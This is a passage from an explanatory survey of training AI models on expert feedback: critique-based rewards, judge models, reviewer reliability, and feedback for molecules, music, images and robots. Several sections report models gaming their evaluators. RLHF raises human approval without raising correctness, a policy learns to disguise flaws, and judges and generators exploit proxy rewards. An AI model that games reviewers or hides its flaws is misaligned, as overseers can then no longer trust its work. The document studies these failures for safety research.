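Omissions cause trouble because a missing sentence has no words to mark. In the paper's example, the critique is that a summary leaves out a writer's fear of rejection. The phrases marked as poor are "first time author" and "finding a good editor", so the policy learns to avoid them even though the critique didn't fault either one. The editor's comment on Mara has a similar problem if the lamp is lit, because the fault is then a reaction missing from the paragraph.

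The reward model also makes mistakes. On general questions, fewer than half of the words it marked down were also marked down by GPT-4o. Human checkers accepted more of the reward model's output, approving 82% of its critiques and marks on this task and 94% on code.

### Teaching the judge to criticise

So far the critique has gone to the policy. It can also go to the judge model that supplies the reward.

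A common way to train a judge is to show it two outputs, have it write a critique of both, and reward it if its final choice matches a person's. With only two choices, the judge can easily match the person's choice for a bad reason. Suppose the editor prefers a version of the lighthouse paragraph with a torch because it removes the contradiction. A judge that prefers the same version because "torch" is a more vivid word than "light" still receives the full reward. Even a judge that guesses at random is right half the time, and each correct guess reinforces whatever critique came before it. This is much less of a problem in mathematics, where a wrong argument seldom leads to the right number.

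The Alibaba paper *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) measured how often a model judging two answers makes the right choice but gives a critique that doesn't match the human one. It used NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 data, which contains people's choices between answers and their critiques. When Gemini 2.5 Pro made the right choice, its critique failed to match the human one 26% of the time. The figure was 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a small model trained specifically as a judge. In one example, a judge chooses the right answer about the French Revolution, but it does so because of the answer's structure and calls both answers factually correct. The human critic preferred that answer because the other one contained historical errors.

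The team's remedy is to reward the judge for giving the right reasons as well:

1. A model extracts the main points from the human critique and from the judge's, leaving out trivial remarks.
2. It compares the two lists and computes an F1 score, which is high only if the judge found most of the person's points and added few others.
3. The judge gets 0 for a wrong choice, 1 for a right choice, and a bonus on top of the 1 if the F1 score is above 0.5.

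Suppose the editor made two main points, about the lamp and the coat. A judge that makes four points, of which only the one about the lamp matches the editor's, has a precision of 1/4 and a recall of 1/2. Its F1 score is 2 × (1/4 × 1/2) / (1/4 + 1/2) = 0.33, so it gets no bonus. A judge that makes both of the editor's points and one other scores 0.8 and gets the bonus. Rewarding recall alone would encourage the judge to list every fault it could think of, and the team observed this kind of exploitation.

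The human critique makes the judge's reasoning much easier to check. On 49 hand-labelled examples, GPT-5 mini could tell whether a critique was sound 86% of the time when it compared the main points with those in the human critique, but only 49% of the time without the human critique.

Since few datasets contain human critiques, the team trained another model to predict the reward on examples without them. This model's accuracy fell unless it kept training as the judge's critiques changed. Giving the bonus only on examples with human critiques worked worse than giving no bonus, which the team attributes to conflicting rewards.

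The judge's choices improved less than the paper suggests. Its main table lists an overall score of 64.8% for the 7B judge across seven tests, but the seven scores average 63.4%. The same judge trained without the critique reward averaged 61.6%, so the gain is 1.9 points. On LitBench, the test closest to an editor's work, accuracy rose only from 65.4% to 65.8%. These tests use recorded preferences as the right answers, so a program can check the judge's choices even though no program could grade the outputs themselves.

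The effect on a policy was larger. The team trained one policy with the critique-rewarded judge and another with a judge rewarded only for its choices, then had four strong models compare their answers to open-ended questions. The first policy won 52% of the comparisons and lost 39%, and its answers were shorter. The critique-rewarded judge also used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs in its critiques, compared with 1,633 for the other judge, and words such as "incorrect" and "unusable" partly replaced "clear" and "comprehensive". People wrote the original critiques, but only models assessed the final answers.

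### Keeping the comment in memory

A company that wants its assistant to follow 30 preferences may not need to train a model. Databricks' *Agent Learning from Human Feedback (ALHF)* describes a commercial assistant that answers questions about a firm's documents. The assistant stores experts' comments and uses them in later answers, without turning them into a reward or changing the model's weights.

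In the company's example, a user asks how to extract the week from a date in a database, and the assistant suggests a function that works in several database systems but not in PostgreSQL, which the firm uses. An expert comments that answers should be compatible with PostgreSQL. The assistant then has to decide which later questions the comment applies to. It should apply to a question about the difference between two dates, but not to one about which charting tool to use.

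The assistant makes this decision separately for each question. It stores every comment, searches for those relevant to the new question, and passes them to the parts of the system that can act on them. The part that searches the documents adds "PostgreSQL" to its query, and the part that writes the answer uses PostgreSQL's functions.

It would be harder to decide when to retrieve the editor's comment. "Give her a torch" is good advice for Mara, but a system that retrieved it for every story set in the dark would recommend a torch too often. The editor probably wants to teach that characters can see only by a light the story has accounted for. If the memory stores the comment word for word, the model has to work out this lesson every time.

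Databricks tested the assistant on questions about the company's documentation. With 32 comments, adherence to expert expectations on unseen questions rose from 11.7% to nearly 80%, and agreement with the reference answers rose by 12 percentage points. Four comments were enough for a visible improvement. Judge models scored both measures, although the questions had reference answers.

Databricks was testing a product it sells. It wrote the comments from a list of expectations it had set in advance, and the adherence judge checked answers against expert expectations of the same kind. Real experts often discover what they want only as they read, and they phrase it less consistently. The systems in the comparison received no comments, so the test shows that the assistant can apply stated preferences to new questions, but not that searching a memory works better than putting all 32 comments into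 every prompt, which would be easy with so few.

### Judging a critique by what it changes

The Alibaba judge gets a bonus for resembling a human critic. A trainer could instead reward a critic for how much the policy's work improves after revision. Suppose the policy writes a paragraph about a lighthouse with an unlit lamp, and the paragraph scores 4 out of 7 because of that flaw. If the critic writes that the paragraph "lacks atmosphere", the policy may add fog without lighting the lamp. If the score stays at 4, the critic's reward is 0. If the critic points out that the lamp is unlit and the score rises to 6, the reward is 2.

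Song and colleagues tried a version of this in which the policy criticised its own work and was rewarded for the critique if the next attempt succeeded. On mathematics, self-revision was no more effective after this training than after GRPO without it. Revision improved considerably when the policy also learned to predict the larger model's critiques. Rewarding useful critiques was therefore not enough, and the policy needed examples of good criticism to learn from.

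Training a judge on human critiques also made its own critiques more useful. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba gave the same pairs of answers to two judges, only one of which was trained on human critiques. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote new answers guided only by one judge's critiques or the other's. On two tasks with checkable answers, the critiques from the judge trained on human ones led to better results. 87.2% of the answers passed a programming test, compared with 82.3% for the other judge, and the figures for mathematics were 68.4% and 67.0%. The difference was only half a point on open-ended questions, which were graded by judge models.

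A small model can be a useful critic. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 47.1% with critiques from GPT-4o, 46.8% with critiques from the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and 48.0% with critiques from a 7-billion-parameter model trained to criticise mathematics. All three critics worked on questions with known answers.

Rewarding a critic for improvement has risks that are likely to be worse for stories. The critic can get the highest reward by writing the whole solution, as the critique of the grid puzzle nearly did, and the policy then learns to copy the critic's prose. The reward also depends on what the policy can fix. If the policy can fix spelling but not plot, the critic will get a higher reward for mentioning the spelling, even though an editor would start with the plot. When no program can measure the improvement, a judge model has to, so the critic may learn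 to steer stories towards whatever the judge scores highly.

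## Who counts as an expert, and what their approval shows

All these methods pass the expert's judgement on to the policy, mistakes included, so the choice of expert limits what training can achieve. A job title is only indirect evidence of good judgement. For training purposes, an expert is someone whose verdicts reflect the quality of the work, who agrees with other competent judges for the right reasons, and who can explain their verdicts well enough for others to apply the same reasoning. Those explanations are necessary for critiques and rubrics but not for comparisons.

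A person can be an expert on one question and not on another. In an opinion piece for the Hindustan Times, the engineer Spurthi Tallam considers a chatbot that explains who qualifies for a government scheme. An official knows whether the chatbot has quoted the rules accurately, while a citizen knows whether anyone could follow its instructions.

### Reviewers who agree and are wrong

Reliability is the consistency of judgements, and validity is whether they measure the right thing. In Tallam's example, the chatbot states the eligibility rules correctly but leaves out the application deadline. If five reviewers check only the rules, all five will approve the answer. Their judgements will be reliable but not valid, and people who rely on the answer may miss the deadline.

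In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program to decide whether it was correct. Hidden tests, about 34 per programming problem, determined whether each program was actually correct. The students' verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with one another but only 0.49 with the test results.

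If two students' verdicts were related only through correctness, they would correlate at about 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. Most of their agreement therefore came from something else, probably the way they checked. The students wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided large or complicated inputs, so they could all accept a program that failed only on such inputs.

### Professional translators and crowd workers

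In translation, the choice of rater can reverse the result. Freitag and colleagues had professional translators and crowd workers (people paid for small online tasks) rate the same translations on the same scale from 0 to 6. For Chinese to English, they compared two human translations with eight machine ones.

| Raters | Number of raters | Human translation A | Human translation B | Best machine translation |
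|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 70 | 5.09 (2nd) | 5.03 (7th) | 5.11 (1st) |
| Professionals | 6 | 4.34 (1st) | 4.29 (2nd) | 4.03 (3rd) |

The machine system that the crowd ranked first came seventh in the professionals' ranking. For English to German, the crowd ranked the freely paraphrased human translation fifth, behind two machine translations, while the professionals ranked it above every machine translation. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers prefer literal translations because these are easier to rate. The professionals also separated the English-to-German systems far more clearly, with 1.84 points between the best and worst, compared with 0.46 for the crowd.

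Each segment had three professional ratings but only one crowd rating, so the professionals' averages were less noisy. Noise alone is unlikely to explain a preference for literal wording, though. A more serious concern is that the professional raters may share conventions with the professional translators, so part of their preference for the human translations may reflect shared training rather than better quality.

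Crowd workers also tend to be too generous. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) describes an earlier comparison across 11 languages in which crowd workers gave machine translations higher scores than professionals did and corrected very little. The researchers attributed this to people without knowledge of translation missing the subtle differences that make one version more suitable. Training on such ratings would do little to improve a policy once its mistakes became subtle.

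### How often physicians agree

Specialists disagree too, even when they apply the same written criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether a model's answer met a criterion. At least two physicians judged each of 29,511 cases, and they disagreed on 22.5%. Their level of agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the physicians passed 77% of answers, and two people who passed answers at random at that rate would disagree on only 35% of cases (2 × 0.77 × 0.23).

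Most of the variation in the physicians' verdicts (81.8%) depended on the particular case, or on how a particular physician read it that day. The choice of criterion explained 15.8%, and differences in general strictness explained only 2.4%. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points, so a few unusually strict or lenient physicians did not cause the disagreement.

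Unclear questions are one cause of expert disagreement that a trainer can control. When a question lacked context or had ambiguous wording, the odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high as for a question with no uncertainty. Genuine medical uncertainty did not change the odds. Filling in the missing context before asking for feedback should therefore reduce disagreement, but only slightly, since this kind of uncertainty explained about 3% of the variation.

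Judge models agree with physicians almost as well as physicians agree with one another. On HealthBench, physicians agreed 55% to 75% of the time, depending on the type of criterion, and GPT-4.1 agreed with them about as often. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, reports that two physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 verdicts about answers from recent models, with a kappa of 0.51. On 52 English conversations, its model graders scored 0.667 to 0.674 for agreement with physicians, compared with 0.728 between physicians.

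These comparisons measure only reliability. A judge model can agree with physicians because it has learned medicine, or because it overlooks the same things they do. The results also don't carry over to every field. On sections of academic papers, the judge models in the Meta study usually preferred a model's text to the published text.

### What noise costs

Suppose several reviewers vote on which of two stories is better, and each is right with probability p, independently of the others. The number of votes needed for the majority to be right 90% of the time is roughly

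n ≈ 1.64 × p(1 − p) / (p − ½)²

The denominator is the square of the reviewer's advantage over guessing, so small differences in skill greatly change the number of votes needed. The majority needs about 41 votes when reviewers are 60% accurate and about 5 when they are 75% accurate. If each vote takes 15 minutes of careful reading, the less accurate group needs more than ten hours for one pair of stories, and the more accurate group needs an hour and a quarter. A trainer could pay the better reviewers eight times as much per vote without spending more.

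In 2024, Wen and colleagues paid reviewers $3 for a correct judgement on a reading question and $1.50 for a wrong one, with a limit of three minutes per question. A reviewer who used all the time and was always right would have earned $60 an hour. At $3 per vote, 41 votes cost $123 and 5 votes cost $15. Most reviewers described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students, so the rates are probably too low for a senior physician or lawyer.

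The calculation fails if reviewers make the same mistakes. Suppose their average accuracy is still 75%, but one pair of stories in five is misleading, for example because a brilliant opening hides a weak plot. Each reviewer is right 25% of the time on these pairs and 87.5% of the time on the rest. A majority of five reviewers now picks the better story in about 81% of pairs instead of 90%. With 41 reviewers, the figure is 80%, because the majority almost always picks the wrong story in the misleading pairs.

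Reviewer i's score for a story can be written as q + b + e_i, where q is the story's true quality, b is a bias that all the reviewers share, and e_i is an individual error. Averaging many scores mostly cancels out the individual errors but leaves q + b. Agreement statistics can't reveal b either, because reviewers who share a bias agree with one another. A reward model trained on their scores will learn the bias as if it were part of quality.

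### When a model may replace an annotator

Researchers often justify a judge model by reporting its agreement with people, without a clear rule for how much is enough. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) sets one. Three chief physicians and an automatic grader judged answers to 159 questions. Each physician's score measured agreement with the other two, and a fourth physician settled any split between those two. The grader was acceptable if its score reached the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% confidence interval included their average. The second option is easier to meet with a smaller sample, which widens the interval, so a mediocre grader can become acceptable because the researchers tested it less.

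Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a test in which a small sample makes it harder to pass. It compares the model with each annotator in turn:

1. At least three people judge the same outputs, usually 50 to 100 of them, and so does the model.
2. The researcher sets one person aside, say editor A, and compares A's verdict and the model's with the verdicts of the remaining editors. For yes-or-no verdicts, the score on an output is the share of those editors who gave the same answer.
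3. The researcher counts how often the model's score is at least as high as A's, and how often A's is at least as high as the model's. Ties count for both.
4. The researcher subtracts a margin, ε, from A's figure because human judgements cost more. The suggested margin is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. A paired t-test then shows whether the model's figure exceeds A's reduced figure by more than chance would explain.
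5. The researcher repeats this for every editor and applies a correction for making several comparisons.
6. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the editors.

Say the model is closer to the other editors on 10 of 100 stories, A is closer on 18, and they tie on 72. The model's figure is 0.82 and A's is 0.90. Subtracting the expert margin reduces A's figure to 0.70, and the test gives

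t = (0.90 − 0.82 − 0.20) / (0.526 / √100) = −2.28

with a p-value of about 0.012, so the model wins. If the other two comparisons come out the same way, the model passes, even though each editor did better than the model nearly twice as often as the reverse. With the crowd margin of 0.1, t is only −0.38 and the model fails.

The margin is therefore widest where human judgement costs the most. This makes sense for labelling a dataset, where a small loss of quality may be worth the saving. A wide margin is riskier when the judge provides a training reward, because training will push the policy toward outputs that the judge overrates.

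The team tested six models, including GPT-4o, on ten datasets. Even within a dataset, the results varied by criterion. Four experts had rated emotional support for queer teenagers on ten aspects, and every model passed on sensitivity but failed on four other aspects, which often required emotional intelligence or an understanding of context. On images of skin lesions, all the models passed for colour but did poorly on shape. A trainer should therefore test each criterion of a rubric separately.

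A judge can also pass without being useful as a reward. In one dataset of summaries, annotators gave the top grade for factual consistency 89% of the time. The only model that passed for factual consistency was Mistral-7B, a weak model that gave the top grade almost as often. A judge that gives nearly every output the same grade matches these annotators well but gives GRPO almost nothing to learn from.

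In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) removed the requirement that the same people judge every item. Their method draws three human verdicts per item, replaces one with the model's, and measures agreement before and after. A model passes if the data show that the replacement raises disagreement by no more than 10%. They tested 201 combinations of 18 models and 20 datasets, since not every model could handle every kind of data. Models passed in 35% of combinations with one standard prompt and in 47% with the best prompt for each. About 100 items were often enough for the test.

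One dataset of labelled photographs had known answers, so the team could check whether the combinations of model and prompt that passed the test were also accurate. Nine combinations were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence for the test, although labelling photographs is very different from judging stories.

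Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, on a scale where 0 is chance, because at very low agreement even random answers can pass. Most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs fell below that level. They also note that people and the model may share a bias, which no test of this kind can detect because it only compares the model with the annotators.

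### Does more approval mean better work?

The case for training on expert approval rests on four premises:

1. Experts approve good outputs more often than bad ones.
2. The reward model or judge model gives high scores to outputs that experts would approve.
3. Training makes high-scoring outputs more common.
4. Approval is as good a guide to quality after training as it was before.

If all four premises hold, training on approval improves the work. Trainers can check how well the proxy matches the experts by collecting fresh verdicts, and reinforcement learning usually raises the scores it optimises. Experts' ability to recognise quality varies by field and by person, but the translation results show that well-chosen experts can do much better than a crowd. The last premise is the hardest to defend, because training changes the outputs that the experts judge.

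Suppose a policy writes 100 experiment plans. Sixty are sound, 30 have an obvious flaw and 10 have a subtle one. Experts approve every sound plan, 10% of those with obvious flaws and 90% of those with subtle flaws, which makes 72 approvals. Training could then change the policy in two ways:

| Policy | Sound | Obvious flaw | Subtle flaw | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 30 | 10 | 72 |
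| Learns to fix obvious flaws | 90 | 0 | 10 | 99 |
| Learns to disguise obvious flaws | 60 | 0 | 40 | 96 |

Expert approval rises sharply whether a policy learns to fix the flaws in its plans or to hide them, but only fixing them makes the plans better. The experts' verdicts barely distinguish the two policies, so what the policy learns depends largely on whether flaws are easier to fix or to hide. Wen and colleagues found that RLHF raised human approval by 6 to 14 percentage points on reading questions and programming while barely improving correctness.

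Even the policy that learned to fix flaws now makes only mistakes that experts usually miss. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) make this concentration of errors central to their objection to plans for AI agents to research how to keep more advanced AI safe. Much of this research consists of what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They argue that approval does not establish correctness on such tasks, and that training on approval leaves the errors reviewers are least likely to catch.

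Experts may also misjudge a model's work because its mistakes may not resemble human ones, which makes experience of reviewing people's work less useful. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test what the test is for. Agents also produce work quickly, which can put reviewers under pressure to hurry. A whole field can also share an error. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible medium, the ether, until experiments and a new theory led them to abandon the idea.

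The objection is an argument, not an experimental result, and it is much stronger for some tasks than for others. Bowkis and colleagues themselves count writing among the fuzzy tasks that people can supervise reliably. A flaw in a short story probably doesn't matter if careful readers never notice it. A flaw in an experiment plan matters even if nobody notices it, but running the experiment may expose it. The objection is most serious where reviewers miss errors and it isn't safe to wait for the consequences, which Bowkis and colleagues believe is true of AI safety research.

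### Three ways to improve the signal

One response is to give reviewers more help. Trainers can select and train them carefully, have the policy point out the decisions its conclusion depends on, or have reviewers deliberate in a structured way. Bowkis and colleagues expect such measures to improve judgement but not to be enough, because some errors are too hard for any human reviewer to detect.

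Help from a model can also bias the reviewer. Tallam describes a study in which crowd workers labelled subjective material with or without a model's suggestions. The suggestions didn't make them faster, but made them more confident and moved their answers towards the model's. But in the MQM study, annotators who corrected a model's error markings did better than those who started from scratch. Suggestions may be safer when each one points to a specific error that the reviewer can check.

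Another approach is to break a task into parts that people can judge more easily. An expert who can't tell whether a long research plan is sound might still be able to check its sample size, controls and statistical method. Debate works similarly: two models narrow their dispute to a single point, and a person settles it. This helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but some parts will still need difficult judgements.

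Combining the verdicts is also hard when the same assumption affects several of them. If each of three checks has a 10% chance of wrongly passing a bad plan, all three will pass it once in 1,000 times when their errors are independent, but once in ten times when the errors all come from one false assumption. Bowkis and colleagues think that existing methods of this kind do not handle shared uncertainty well enough.

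The last reply is to train the policy on related tasks that people can score reliably and hope that the skill carries over. A policy might learn to predict the results of experiments, for example, and become better at planning them. But someone still has to judge the plans to find out whether the skill has carried over, and plans are hard to judge reliably.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing ways to help non-experts supervise a model, using tasks that are hard for non-experts to supervise but easy for experts. Non-experts would supervise the model with each kind of help, and experts would then judge which kind led to better work. Researchers could also use research problems that scientists solved after the model's training data ended, because they would know the answers but the model would not.

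## Expert feedback for molecules, music, images and robots

An expert needs a long time to judge a research plan, but only a few seconds to compare two short clips of a robot moving. A chemist can choose between two molecules almost as quickly, though checking the choice in a laboratory may take months. These differences affect which form of feedback a trainer should collect and how much the trainer can trust it.

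### A backflip learned from 900 comparisons

The version of RLHF now used for language models goes back to experiments on simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips because it is unclear how to write a reward for that task by hand. A person watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the one that looked more like a backflip, called a tie or skipped the pair. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and do it again.

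The reward model scored each moment of movement, and a clip's score was the sum of these scores. The team fitted the scores to people's choices between clips with the Bradley–Terry formula. To reduce the effect of careless answers on the reward model, the team assumed that people choose at random 10% of the time. Suppose the scores give clip A a 99% chance of being chosen, but the person picks B. Without the adjustment, the penalty is −ln 0.01, or 4.6. With it, the probability of choosing B is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059, and the penalty falls to 2.8.

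To reduce the number of comparisons needed, the team trained three reward models on different samples of the data and asked people mainly about pairs on which the models disagreed. On some tasks, this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

The team also tested the method on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons per game. The researchers hid each game's score during training and used it afterwards to measure success. The policy learned a lot on most games and matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some. In the racing game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards passing another car, which taught the policy more than the score did, because random driving rarely passes a car. In Q*bert, the policy never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.

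None of these tasks required expert judges. Contractors judged the games after reading one or two sentences about each, and took three to five seconds per comparison. The researchers judged the backflip themselves. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing.

The experiments also showed why people need to keep giving feedback as the policy changes. When the team collected all its comparisons at the start of training, the Pong policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless identical rallies. The reward model had learned only part of what winning requires because it was trained only on early comparisons.

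### Which molecule would a chemist pursue?

Choosing a promising drug molecule takes years of training. For *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning* (2023), Choung, Vianello and colleagues collected more than 5,000 comparisons from 35 chemists at the drug company Novartis. In each comparison, a chemist saw two molecules and picked the one they would follow up early in a search for a new drug. The team kept the question vague so that chemists would answer quickly and by instinct.

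In two trial rounds, with 9 and 14 chemists, everyone in a round judged the same 200 pairs of molecules, plus 20 repeated pairs to check their consistency. The kappa for agreement between chemists was 0.40 in the first round and 0.32 in the second. If chemists choose each side equally often, two of them would pick the same molecule about 70% of the time in the first round and 66% in the second. Chemists agreed more with their own earlier choices, with kappas of 0.60 and 0.59.

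After the first round, the chemists complained about "plague vs. cholera" pairs, in which both molecules contained a feature known to be toxic. The team removed molecules with such features. A form with a "neither" option would have recorded that the chemists considered both molecules bad.

The team then trained a small neural network to score each molecule, again by fitting score differences to choices. After each batch of 1,000 answers, the team selected new pairs that the network was uncertain about. They measured accuracy by AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. On comparisons held out from training, accuracy rose from about 0.60 with 1,000 comparisons to more than 0.74 with 5,000, and was still rising when collection ended. On the trial rounds, which the network had never trained on, accuracy improved over the first three batches and then stayed near 0.75.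 The trial sets were small, so this plateau may not mean that further comparisons had stopped helping.

The chemists' disagreements also limit how well a single score can predict their choices. In the main rounds, only one chemist judged each pair, and the network treated all 35 chemists as one person, so it couldn't distinguish a careless answer from a difference in taste. An older study, *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist*, found that such differences can be large, with one chemist choosing mainly by size and another mainly by polarity.

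The score captured something that standard formulas miss, since its correlation with each of the usual computed properties, including a popular measure of drug-likeness, stayed below about 0.4. However, nobody made or tested the molecules, so it is unknown whether the chemists were right. They also judged without the measurements of activity and toxicity that a real project would have. *The Chemical Imitation Game* lists other questions that an experienced chemist asks, such as whether a molecule is affordable to make and new enough to patent.

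### High-scoring molecules that chemists would reject

A molecule generator is a policy that writes chemical structures, so a chemist's score can serve as its reward. Choung and colleagues used their score to steer an existing generator. Optimising for molecules the chemists should like produced reasonable mixtures of rings and common drug fragments, while reversing the goal produced long, floppy chains and reactive groups. The team judged these results by eye.

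Over-optimising a proxy score learned from chemists' preferences made the molecules worse. Choung and colleagues found it useful to stop once the predicted score approached the limit of the range in their data. Beyond that point, the generator produced odd or chemically invalid structures, which they attribute to its exploiting the score on kinds of molecule absent from the network's training data.

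A reward based on physics has similar weaknesses. Docking programs estimate how well a molecule fits into a protein. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules* (van den Broek, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes running a generator with a docking score as its only reward. The generator attached long, flexible tails to a shared core, and the tails raised the score by reaching extra contact points on the protein. A chemist would reject these molecules as hard to make and unlikely to behave well in the body. Penalties for flexibility and size can prevent these tails, but may also rule out useful molecules.

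In *Human-in-the-loop active learning for goal-oriented molecule generation* (Nahal, Menke and colleagues, 2024), chemists corrected a reward while the generator was exploiting it. The generator was searching for molecules that bind to the dopamine D2 receptor, a protein in the brain. The reward combined a predictor of binding with scores for drug-likeness and for a low risk of heart rhythm problems. In each of three rounds, a chemist used a slider from 0 to 100% to rate how likely each of 50 generated molecules was to bind. A setting of 40% counted as "not a binder" with 60% confidence, and retraining the predictor gave more weight to confident answers. The generator then continued with the revised reward.

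A separate model, which the researchers treated as the truth, assessed the 500 best molecules from each run. Both binding columns show average probabilities.

| Feedback | Binding according to the predictor | Binding according to the reference model | Average error of the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Chemist 1 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Chemist 2 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
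| Chemist 3 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.10 |

Without feedback, the predictor made nearly certain predictions about molecules that had an even chance of binding. Feedback from each of the three chemists reduced this overconfidence, but only the third chemist's feedback clearly improved the molecules.

The wording of the question may explain part of the difference. The researchers asked the first two chemists how much they would prioritise each molecule as a binder. Chemist 1 took this to mean how good a starting point for a drug the molecule would be, and favoured molecules that looked stable and easy to make. The molecules became easier to make, although the feedback was supposed to concern binding. The researchers then changed the question to ask whether the chemist agreed with the prediction, and chemist 3 understood it as intended. But chemist 3 also had more experience in medicinal chemistry,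 so the experiment can't separate the effect of the wording from that of expertise. All three chemists were co-authors of the paper, and no laboratory tested the molecules.

The chemists answered through *Metis*, an interface that can also collect more detailed feedback. A chemist can like or dislike a whole molecule, or flag the parts that make it good or bad. The likes and dislikes are used to train a reward model. The flagged parts can define a reward directly, which rises when a molecule contains parts flagged as good and falls when it contains parts flagged as bad. Flagging parts of a molecule is like marking errors in a translation, and it could have shown that chemist 1 was judging ease of synthesis.

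Such feedback is still rare. *From Generalist to Specialist* (2024), a survey of language models for chemistry, reports that software and AI models supply most rewards, because useful human feedback requires deep knowledge and there are few good tools for collecting it. Van den Broek and colleagues propose a weekly panel of experienced drug developers, who would compare pairs of molecules using a short rubric covering synthesis, safety, novelty and clinical plausibility. Fixed filters would exclude known hazards whatever the panel preferred. They have not yet tested this proposal.

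### Music and images: experts or users?

A chemist's preference is useful because it predicts how a molecule will perform, but a listener's preference for a song may itself be the outcome the trainer wants. For *MusicRL* (2024), Cideron, Girgin and colleagues at Google therefore collected 300,000 comparisons from ordinary users of MusicLM, which generates music from a written description. They trained a reward model on these comparisons and used it to adjust MusicLM through reinforcement learning. In a separate run, they rewarded MusicLM for audio quality, based on ratings from selected raters, and for how well the music matched the description.

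Human raters preferred music from both adjusted models to music from the original, and they most liked music from a model trained on both kinds of reward. Audio quality and fit to the description explained only part of people's preferences, so a rubric with just those two criteria would have missed some of what listeners enjoyed.

The comparisons don't show what else listeners enjoyed, because users didn't explain their choices. Listening also takes time, because raters can't skim a clip. If each comparison requires hearing two 30-second clips in full, 300,000 comparisons take 5,000 hours. A company can spread that time over its users at little cost, but it could hardly ask composers for that many hours.

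Images allow more precise feedback because a rater can point to a fault. In *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), Liang, He and colleagues collected such feedback on 18,000 generated images. Suppose someone asks for "a black cat on a red chair" and gets a five-legged cat on a blue chair. The annotator marks the extra leg as implausible and the chair as a mismatch, and selects the word "red" in the request. The annotator also rates the whole image for plausibility, match to the request, appearance and overall quality.

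The team trained a model to predict all these marks and scores for new images. They used the predicted scores to help select good images for further training of a generator, and the predicted marks to find which areas of a faulty image to repaint. The improvements carried over to a generator whose images were not in the collection. Annotators can supply most of this feedback after some training, because noticing that a cat has the wrong number of legs doesn't require an artist's skill. An illustrator's judgement would matter more for faults of composition or style, which may have no single location to mark.

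### Corrections and critiques for robots

Suppose a robot arm putting a lid on a box is moving too far left. A skilled operator can take the controls and steer it to the right. This correction demonstrates an action, which the robot can learn to imitate in that position. The operator could instead say, "You're too far left." This critique describes the fault and applies to many positions, but the robot still has to work out how far to move. Operators often combine the two, as in "too far left, move towards the hinge".

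Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi (2026), in *From Words To Rewards*, show why a system has to distinguish evaluations from corrections. In their experiment, 26 people guided an agent across a grid containing landmarks such as a clock and a lamp. Only the participants could see the right path. A participant who said "To the left of the lamp is good" might be praising a square the agent had already crossed or recommending one it should try. A language model therefore first classified each remark as an evaluation or a correction, then identified the squares the remark referred to and labelled each one good or bad.

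The agent started with an estimated reward of 0.5 for every square. One good label raised the estimate to 0.75 and one bad label lowered it to 0.25. The agent then planned the path with the highest total reward, and the participant commented again. Over four rounds, comments from participants who had received guidance on phrasing worked better than choices between two paths or general remarks such as "It is terrible". In the early rounds, they even worked better than giving the agent the true reward for every square it had visited. A comment such as "Go above the clock" can identify a good square that the agent has never reached.

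Guidance on phrasing mattered because some participants told the agent to follow the grey path to the star, but the agent couldn't see either one. The participants weren't skilled operators, and a grid is far simpler than a robot arm. But operators may make the same mistake by referring to something outside the robot's camera view.

Training can also use critiques without turning them into a reward. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, start with a small set of expert demonstrations and a larger set of mixed quality:

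1. A program describes every action in three short phrases: how far the task has progressed, whether the action is good, and how the robot should move.
2. A language model learns to predict this description from the robot's situation and action.
3. The policy learns to imitate the expert's actions. It also receives a penalty when its own action makes the expert's description less likely than the expert's action does.

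If ℓ measures how badly an action fits the expert's description, the penalty is

max(0, ℓ(policy's action) − ℓ(expert's action))

If the expert's action has a value of 0.9 and the policy's has 0.2, the penalty is 0.7. It falls to zero once the policy's action fits the description as well as the expert's.

The team tested the method on eight simulated tasks. The table shows success rates for a simple type of policy on two of them.

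| Training signal | Pushing two blocks | Closing a box |
|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstrations only | 34.4% | 54.8% |
| Demonstrations and a single reward | 38.8% | 63.6% |
| Demonstrations and categories | 40.4% | 82.0% |
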